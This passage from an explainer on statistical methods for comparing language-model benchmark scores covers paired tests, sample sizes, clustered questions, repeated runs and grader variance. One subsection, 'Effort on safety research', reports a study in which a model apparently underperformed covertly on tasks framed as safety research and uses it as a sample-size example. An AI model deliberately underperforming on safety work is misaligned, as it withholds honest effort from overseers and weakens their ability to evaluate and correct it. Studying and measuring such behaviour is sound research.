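The difference between two models' scores can be significant even when their error bars overlap. Many readers compare models by checking for overlap, which Arawjo lists among common practices that do not show whether the models differ. Suppose one model gets 140 of 200 questions right and another gets 160 of a different 200. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 63.3% to 75.9% and 73.9% to 85.0%, overlap by two points, but the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

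The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two margins of error. For the true scores to meet where the intervals touch, one observed score would have to be too low by its full margin and the other too high by its full margin, and those two errors rarely occur together. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the intervals separate when the gap exceeds 1.96(s₁ + s₂), using the Wald interval for simplicity. The difference is significant at the 5% level when the gap exceeds 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²). The first threshold is always larger because (s₁ + s₂)² exceeds s₁² + s₂² by 2s₁s₂.

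With equal standard errors, two intervals that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. The overlap rule and the significance test require nearly the same gap between scores when one test has many more questions than the other. For models with similar scores, the gap required by the overlap rule is 41% larger when the tests are the same size, and 18% larger when one has 200 questions and the other has 5,000.

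If the 95% intervals for two independent scores don't overlap, that is good evidence that the models differ, but overlap is not evidence that they are equal. An author who wants readers to judge by overlap could draw 83% intervals instead, which just touch when the p-value is 0.05 if the standard errors are equal. Few readers would expect 83% intervals, and it is simpler to report an interval for the difference.

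### Scores on separate questions

When two scores are independent, their variances add up. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose model A scores 70% on 200 questions and model B scores 76% on another 200. Their standard errors are 3.2 and 3.0 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2.7 to 14.7 points, so B may be much better than A or slightly worse. The p-value is about 0.18.

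The unpaired formula needs only the two scores and the number of questions used for each, so anyone can apply it to a published table. It also works when the evaluators used different random subsets of a benchmark. But if both models answered the same questions, it ignores useful information.

### Scores on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models' scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and analysing the differences. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions.

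For right-or-wrong marks, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Let b be the number of questions that only model B gets right, and a the number that only model A gets right. B's lead is (b − a)/n, and its standard error is approximately

paired standard error = √(a + b − (b − a)²/n)/n

Suppose A and B answer the same 200 questions and again score 70% and 76%, so A gets 140 right and B gets 152. The questions only B gets right must outnumber those only A gets right by 12, but the scores don't show how many there are of each. The table gives two possibilities.

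| | 48 disagreements | 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 122 | 136 |
| Only B right | 30 | 16 |
| Only A right | 18 | 4 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 44 |
| Correlation between the marks | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% interval for B's lead | −0.7 to 12.7 points | 1.7 to 10.3 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.11 | 0.012 |

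B leads by six points in both columns, but the lead is significant only in the second. An evaluator who doesn't have the individual marks can get the same standard errors from √(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂), where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. Miller recommends that developers publish this correlation along with the differences and their standard errors. Positive correlation makes the comparison more precise. As Bowyer and colleagues note, negative correlation could make it less precise, but is unusual for two models on the same test.

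#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each of these is as likely to be a win for A as for B. When 48 disagreements split 30 to 18, the p-value from the exact version of the test is the probability that 48 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 11%. For 20 disagreements split 16 to 4, it is only 1.2%.

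Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, use an approximate version with a continuity correction. They tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one grammatically standard and one not. Their formula is

χ² = (|b − a| − 1)²/(a + b)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For 30 wins against 18 it gives 2.52, and for 16 against 4 it gives 6.05. The corresponding p-values are 0.11 and 0.014, close to the exact ones.

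McNemar's test can also compare two measurements of a single model. Babarytskyi and colleagues scored every model twice, once by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences and once by asking it which sentence was correct, and also used the test to compare the two results.

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the p-value of a test that compares wins with losses, but they do affect the size of the difference. Thirty wins against 18 is a lead of six percentage points on 200 questions but only 0.6 points on 2,000, with the same p-value. Readers therefore need the interval for the difference as well as the p-value.

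#### What the totals hide

A published table usually gives total scores without the results for each question, which a paired test needs. If A gets 140 and B gets 152 of the same 200 questions right, the number of questions that only one model got right could be anywhere from 12 to 108. If B gets everything right that A does, those questions split 12 to 0 in B's favor and the exact p-value is 0.0005. If the models never fail on the same question, the split is 60 to 48 and the p-value is about 0.29. The unpaired formula needs only the totals and gives 0.18, which is usually conservative for models that took the same test.

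Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and three real benchmarks to show why differences in scores need testing. Only Galleon's lead on one benchmark is statistically significant, though a reader who counts wins would probably choose Dreadnought, which leads on the other two. Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval's 164 programming problems is 3.1 points, with a paired 95% interval of −1.0 to 7.2. Its lead on a multilingual mathematics test is 2.7 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 6.1 after an adjustment for related questions. Galleon's lead on MATH is only 2.5 points, but MATH has 5,000 questions, and the interval of 1.2 to 3.8 excludes zero.

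### How many questions a comparison needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate its minimum detectable effect, δ, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

Miller's calculation starts with the variance of the difference between two models on one question. One part of it, ω², comes from the questions themselves. If each model answered every question infinitely often, model A might average 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another while model B averaged 0.7 on both, and ω² is the variance of such differences across questions. The rest comes from the randomness of individual answers. If σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer from each model, and the models answer each question K_A and K_B times, the variance per question is

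V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

and the standard error of the difference over n questions is √(V/n).

For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences form a bell curve around the true difference δ, and 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below δ. The test therefore has 80% power when that point coincides with the significance threshold, so that δ − 0.842 standard errors = 1.96 standard errors. This gives

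δ = (1.96 + 0.842) × √(V/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × V/δ²

The constant is about 7.85.

#### Miller's two examples

In the first example, an evaluator wants to detect a difference of three percentage points. Miller sets V at 1/9 and assumes that individual answers add no randomness. The formula then gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

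Miller makes a slip in deriving 1/9. The example assumes that each model's average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12, which is 1/12, not 1/9. With 1/12, the test would need about 727 questions. A correlation of one third, which is also plausible, would give 1/9, so the advice doesn't depend on the slip.

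The assumption that answers aren't random matters more. It holds if the evaluator scores each question by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which is possible when a model answers at once without reasoning. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, randomness adds 1/6 per model by Miller's figures, raising V from 1/9 to 4/9. Detecting a three-point difference would then take about 3,900 questions, or about 1,260 if each model answered every question ten times.

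Miller's second example includes this randomness and fixes the test at 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Miller reports a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 after rounding.) Even unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6 points, because repetition doesn't reduce ω². A test of this size can't reliably detect the two- or three-point differences that often separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

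Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise get it right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise get it right 40% of the time. If the original probabilities of a correct answer were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Asking each question more than once can't reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature may also change the score that the evaluator set out to measure.

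#### A shortcut for right-or-wrong marks

When each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, V is approximately the share of questions that only one model gets right. In the worked example, that share is 24% with 48 disagreements and 10% with 20. The table gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power and a 5% significance level. The column for separate questions assumes that both models score about 70%.

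| Questions | Separate questions | Same questions, 24% disagreement | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.8 points | 9.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 300 | 10.5 points | 7.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 8.1 points | 6.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

With a few hundred questions, a paired comparison of similar models can detect a difference of five or six points, while a comparison in which each model answers different questions can detect only differences of ten points or more. A new version of a model usually agrees with its predecessor more often than unrelated models agree with each other, so small improvements are easier to detect within a model family. The evaluator has to estimate beforehand how often the models will disagree, for instance from earlier results on a similar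 test.

### Methods for smaller samples

The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, which Bowyer and colleagues distrust on small tests. They also simulated comparisons between two models, again with 3 to 100 questions. When the scores were independent and the tests small, confidence intervals based on the theorem contained the true difference between the models far less often than intended.

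Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that extends the Beta-Bernoulli interval. A computer draws a plausible accuracy for each model from its beta distribution, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. In simulation, coverage was close to the target at every sample size, although the simulation again drew true accuracies exactly as the method assumes.

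The method also gives the probability that one model is better, which a p-value can't do. If one model answers 152 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 140 of a separate 200, the probability that the first is better is about 91%, assuming every accuracy was equally likely beforehand. The same result has a p-value of 0.18, so readers may form quite different impressions of the evidence depending on which figure they see.

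They also tested intervals for the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of a right answer by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For 76% against 70%, it is (0.76/0.24)/(0.70/0.30), or 1.36. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test never fell short of their stated coverage but were too wide when there were few questions. The Bayesian intervals again performed well.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons in which the two models' marks were usually positively correlated. All the non-Bayesian methods they tried had coverage well below the target on small tests. Their own method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each combination by how well it fits the observed marks. They recommend this method because pairing makes the intervals narrower, but they consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian method a reasonable alternative.

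Arawjo found that this paired method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that fewer combinations fit a larger set of data. With several hundred questions, most of the 10,000 draws receive almost no weight, so the interval depends on the few that remain. More draws should help, but an evaluator who copies the published settings may not notice the problem.

Arawjo instead recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each model's count of questions that only it got right, adds two to the total number of questions, and then applies the ordinary paired formula. With 200 questions this changes little. The interval for B's lead becomes −0.9 to 12.8 points with 48 disagreements, and 1.5 to 10.4 with 20.

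In Arawjo's simulations of tests with up to 100 questions, the lowest coverage of the Bonett-Price interval was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian paired method. Bootstrap intervals did far worse, averaging 78.1%. Many of the simulated cases deliberately gave nearly all the wins to one model, which greatly lowered the bootstrap's average. On samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap's coverage was 95.5% with 100 questions but only 83.0% with 15.

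Arawjo recommends calculating the p-value with mid-p, a variant of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the simulations, the ordinary exact test was stricter than intended, with a false positive rate of 1.0%, and it detected real differences 28% of the time. Mid-p raised these rates to 1.9% and 33%. For 30 wins against 18, mid-p gives 0.085 instead of 0.11, and for 16 against 4 it gives 0.007 instead of 0.012.

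### Recent comparisons

#### Impossible engineering problems

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 25 difficult mechanics problems. The scores ranged from 0 to 25, and seven models solved between 22 and 25. For a model that solves 23, the Wilson interval is 75% to 98%, so Yang and Wang conclude that the problems can't distinguish between those seven.

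McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. In the exact two-sided version, the smallest lead that can give a p-value below 0.05 is six questions, with six wins and no losses (p = 0.031). Five wins and no losses give 0.0625. This minimum applies however many questions the benchmark has, and no two models with scores between 22 and 25 can differ by that much.

A small test can still detect a large difference. Yang and Wang also counted how many of 30 physically impossible problems each model rejected. Each problem had been made impossible by changing a value or assumption. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7. In the most even split those totals allow, 23 problems would be rejected only by GPT-5.5 and 2 only by Opus 4.8, giving a p-value of about 0.00002. That would be well below the significance threshold even after correcting for all 91 pairs of models. On the 25 solvable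 problems, however, Opus 4.8 did slightly better, solving 19 while GPT-5.5 solved 16.

#### Leading models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, a difference of about 11 questions.

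If each model had answered a separate set of 544 questions once, the Wilson intervals would be 94.0% to 97.3% and 96.4% to 98.9%, and the p-value for the difference would be about 0.05. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 1,140 questions per model. But both models answered the same questions, six times each, which makes the comparison more precise. The questions also come in 136 families of four close variants, which makes the comparison less precise if models tend to fail on whole families. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals. An analyst could compare two models in the same way by resampling the families and recalculating the difference each time.

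The top five models differ more on a stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. The five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Each family's score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed p(1 − p), and the standard error of this 11.9-point gap is at most 4.1 points even without pairing. The p-value is therefore at most 0.004, which stays below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs of models. This measure separates models with nearly equal accuracy on a single try because one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail a family.

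#### Effort on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. If the two groups of items were independent, detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power at the 5% level would take

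n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84)/0.06²

or about 490 items in each group. With 200 in each, 20 completed items against 32 would give a p-value of about 0.07. Matching the tasks should reduce the number required, because a task that is hard under one framing is usually hard under the other. If the correlation between matched items were 0.5, about 250 pairs would be enough. Items from the same task are probably related to each other, which would raise the number again.

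OpenAI also found essentially no gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the two models and the guessing threshold, a significant gap for one model and none for another does not establish that the gaps differ. An analyst would have to subtract one gap from the other and test the result. This difference depends on four measured rates instead of two, so its variance is about twice that of a single gap if the rates are similar. Showing that one model's gap is six points larger than another's would take about 980 items in each of four independent groups.

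#### Two rules for 378 pairs of models

Epstein scored 28 models on 135 to 137 questions each from AusClinBench, the test of Australian clinical rules. Epstein treated two models as different if their 95% Wilson intervals did not overlap, and checked this rule by running an exact McNemar test on each of the 378 pairs of models. For these tests, Epstein used only the questions scored for both models, counted refusals as wrong and applied Holm's correction.

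The overlap rule separated 155 pairs and the McNemar tests separated 154. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the two rules are strict for different reasons. The overlap rule ignores that the models answered the same questions, and it doesn't adjust for the number of pairs. McNemar's test gains power from the shared questions, but Holm's correction requires very small p-values. After 154 significant results, the next pair needed a p-value of about 0.0002 or less.

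Neither rule separates any two of the five highest-scoring models in the main set, which Epstein ran through a common interface. The highest of the five, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% (interval 87.1% to 96.0%), and the lowest, Claude Fable 5, scored 82.2% (74.9% to 87.8%), so their intervals overlap by less than a point. An unpaired test of these two models alone would give a p-value of about 0.008. That would be good evidence if someone had chosen the pair in advance, but it is much weaker for one pair among 378. The ten-point gap may well be real, but Epstein concludes only that the results support no order among the five.

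The next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 79.6%, differs from the top two under both rules but not from the other three, and those three do not differ from the top two either. The models therefore can't be sorted into groups of equals. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about $0.75 per million tokens, while Claude Fable 5.1 costs $5 to $10 and scores 83.9%. The unpaired 95% interval for Fable 5.1's lead runs from −4.8 to 13.4 points, so the test doesn't show that the cheaper model is just as good and can't rule out a substantial advantage for the more expensive one.

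Epstein uses the same kind of paired test within single questions. Four items cover a non-Indigenous patient and an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient side by side. Among 112 answers, 11 were wrong only about the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient and 4 were wrong only about the other. The exact p-value is 0.12. The direction of the difference is worrying, but with only 15 such answers, significance at the 5% level would have required a split of at least 12 to 3.

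## Dependent trials and other errors the interval leaves out

The Wilson interval reaches its stated coverage only if the trials are independent. Evaluators often break this condition by asking the same questions several times or by taking many questions from one source.

### Why 200 questions answered five times are not 1,000 trials

If a model answers 200 two-option questions five times each, counting the answers as 1,000 independent trials can overstate the sample size. Suppose the model guesses at random the first time it sees each question and repeats that guess the other four times. The 800 repeated answers add no information. With 1,000 independent trials, any score above 53.1% or below 46.9% would differ significantly from guessing at the 95% level. This model would score outside those limits about 36% of the time instead of 5%.

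If a model had the same chance of success on every question and answered afresh each time, it would produce 1,000 independent trials. Most models lie between these two cases, and Miller's split of the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers shows where each one falls.

In Miller's example, where the model's chance x of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, question choice contributes 1/12 to the variance per question and answer randomness contributes 1/6. (These are the variance of x, 1/3 − 1/4, and the average of x(1 − x), 1/2 − 1/3.) With K answers to each of n questions, only the 1/6 shrinks:

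variance of the score = (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n = 1/(4n) × (1 + 2/K)/3

The factor (1 + 2/K)/3 is the variance with K answers per question divided by the variance with one. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction approaches two thirds as K grows. The table applies the formula to 200 questions and compares the results with those from treating every answer as an independent trial.

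| Answers per question | Correct standard error | Standard error if all answers were independent | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 95% |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.5 points | 91% |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 80% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 67% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 0.4 points | 26% |

To get the correct standard error, an analyst averages the marks for each of the 200 questions, then uses the spread of those averages. If new questions are available, asking 1,000 different questions once is better than asking 200 questions five times, because the standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 2.4. Arawjo's evalstats package includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo has not yet reported tests of its coverage.

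Repetition often helps more when two models answer the same questions, because pairing cancels much of the variance from question choice but none of the variance from randomness in each model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated these two sources of variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, question choice usually contributed less than half as much standard error as answer randomness. If it contributed exactly half as much, unlimited repetition would remove 80% of the variance.

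Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the analyst uses one answer per problem and ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems. Accounting for this pairing lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging each model's scores over multiple answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

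Wang's measurements also support Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total variance was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, which repeating each question can't reduce.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Some evaluators run the same benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as the error. This leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions. In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One always gets 50 right and the other 52, so the measured error is zero. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, either score would typically change by about five points.

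Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the questions themselves matter, as with a list of important unsolved problems. People who quote a benchmark score as a sign of general ability are talking about generalized accuracy.

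Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different standard errors. If a model answers 200 questions five times each, and the questions vary in difficulty as in Miller's example, the standard error is 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy, where only the randomness of the answers counts, and 2.4 points for generalized accuracy. Treating the answers as 1,000 independent trials gives 1.6 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy.

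NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the test of work in a computer terminal, illustrates this. Its intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, and found that they overlap for all 16 pairs.

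#### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, p is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, and

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The analysis estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the marks. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, usually a bell curve, so it can estimate how the models would do on new questions from the same population.

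The team tested this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, but its intervals were narrower, even than those for averages of repeated answers.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above, for example, assumes that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, which is false if some models are better at chemistry and others at physics. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data. But a small test provides little data for checking them or for fitting the model, and Arawjo gives the difficulty of fitting mixed models to small samples as one reason to build separate tools for such samples.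 A mixed model also can't correct for a benchmark whose questions don't represent the population the evaluator cares about.

The estimates also show that chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

An evaluator can also use the mixed model to decide whether to add questions or repeat them. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they answered each question more consistently than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. So repeating questions would improve the estimate more on the logic task, and adding questions would improve it more on the table task.

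### Clusters of related questions

A cluster is a group of questions that share a source, such as a reading passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several of the questions wrong, so a fifth question about the same passage provides less new information than a first question about a different passage.

Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this. The analyst subtracts the overall score from each mark, adds up these deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares:

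clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals)/n

For example, suppose a model scores 70% overall and gets all five questions about one passage right. Each mark deviates from the mean by 0.3. The clustered formula adds the five deviations to get 1.5, then squares the total to get 2.25. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, which adds up to only 0.45. If the marks within clusters are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the two formulas give about the same result. For a paired comparison, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between the two models' marks.

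Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the clustered standard error, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
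|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly four times as many questions as MGSM, but its effective sample size is only about 45% larger. RACE-H's effective sample size is only a little smaller than its number of questions, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

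#### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a score. Suppose every cluster has m questions, each mark has variance v, and any two marks in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of the m marks then has variance mv from the individual marks plus m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs, which equals mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Without correlation it would be mv, so

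design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a benchmark has 200 questions, five on each of 40 passages, and the correlation between results on the same passage is ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the effective sample size is about 91. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Replacing n with the effective sample size is a rough way to adapt the Wilson interval. For 140 right answers, this widens the 95% interval from 63.3%–75.9% to 59.9%–78.5%.

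The same formula applies to repeated answers, because the answers to one question form a cluster. In Miller's example, question choice contributes 1/12 to a total variance of 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. With five answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 4/3, and 1,000 answers are equivalent to 429 independent trials. The standard error is 2.4 points, as before.

Clustering doesn't affect the threshold for guessing if the model makes a fresh guess on each question, because its results are then independent even when questions share a passage. The usual threshold is no longer correct if a model without the relevant knowledge answers in a consistent pattern, such as choosing "yes" for every question about a passage when the right answers within a passage also tend to match.

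#### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and it needs enough clusters to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues tested it with simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. They drew an overall accuracy for each model, then an accuracy for each cluster that varied around the overall one. On small tests, ordinary and clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem both contained the true accuracy less often than their stated confidence level. The Wilson interval, which assumes independent questions, also failed to match its stated level.

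Only a Bayesian interval that allowed for clusters had the right coverage at every size. It works like the paper's method for paired comparisons, but draws pairs of values for overall accuracy and degree of clustering.

Bowyer and colleagues' data matched the Bayesian method's starting assumptions, as in their simulations of single scores, and this favours the method. The clustering was also strong, with a median ρ of about 0.59. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for their clustered case, although statisticians have developed corrections for clustered standard errors with few clusters. These corrections still rely on the clusters in the sample, so they help little when there are only two or three.

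### Qiu's experiments with templates and code repositories

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of clustering on real results. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and each simulated evaluation included 16 attempts per problem. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems 1,000 times, changing only the number of templates they came from.

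| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses only the spread of the marks and the number of problems. With ten templates, it missed the model's accuracy on the full pool about half the time. Two equally good models tested on different ten-template sets could easily score ten points apart.

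The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Doubling the test from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

The square root of 7.7 is 2.8, but the measured standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5. The difference arises because the comparison set of 100 templates includes a large part of the available pool of 250, so its score varies less from draw to draw than it would with an unlimited supply. When Qiu accounted for this, the predicted factor was 3.49, and the factor measured on separate data was 3.52.

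#### Subsets of SWE-bench Verified

The 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 systems and simulated a developer running only 40 tasks to save money. With 40 tasks chosen at random, the standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, it was 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than choosing at random.

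Tasks from one repository are much less alike than problems from one template. The typical correlation was only about 0.04, much of it because some repositories had harder tasks than others. Even a correlation this small has a noticeable effect with 20 tasks per repository, because the formula for the design effect multiplies it by 19, giving 1 + 19 × 0.04, or about 1.8.

Resampling whole repositories, the usual remedy, failed badly here. The resulting intervals contained the correct value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Tasks from a single repository contain no information about how scores differ between repositories.

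Qiu instead took ρ from earlier results and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On SWE-bench, results from ten other systems were enough to bring coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository, and results from three were nearly as good. On GSM-Symbolic, estimates from 15 separate source questions brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. The method did not work for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and its coverage there was 76% for ten templates.

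An analyst using this method also has to decide which groups count as clusters. Qiu divided MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within the groups. When the simulated tests included only some of the groups, ordinary intervals had 58% coverage. When every test kept the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, coverage was 99% without any correction. The variance had come from changes in the mix, which an evaluator can hold constant. Groups need a correction only if another version of the test would use different ones, such as new passages or templates.

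### Errors that more trials do not reduce

#### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will then score about 76%, assuming its wrong answers never match the faulty keys. If it is marked right on 152 of 200 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is 69.6% to 81.4%, which includes the true accuracy. If it is marked right on 3,800 of 5,000, the interval narrows to 74.8% to 77.2% and excludes the true accuracy.

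Difficulty estimates from a mixed model can help find errors in the answer key. A question on which the strongest models are nearly always marked wrong may be very hard, but its key is worth checking.

#### The choice of prompt and grader

An evaluator who uses a single prompt measures performance only with that prompt, and adding more questions doesn't change this. The effect of wording can be small. Messing found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings that asked for the same kind of answer. A fifth wording left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer responses. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have increased the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

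Many evaluations also use a language model to grade free-text answers, which requires choosing a grader and a prompt. Messing tested the effect of this choice on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Three model graders scored every match with five prompts each, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. A 95% interval based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one combination, which differed from the average over all 15.

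Using several graders and prompts reduces this error. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running five prompts eight times each with the three graders would cost 120 times as much as a single run with one grader and one prompt, and would reduce the error by only another 5%. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the graders share.

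#### Biased graders

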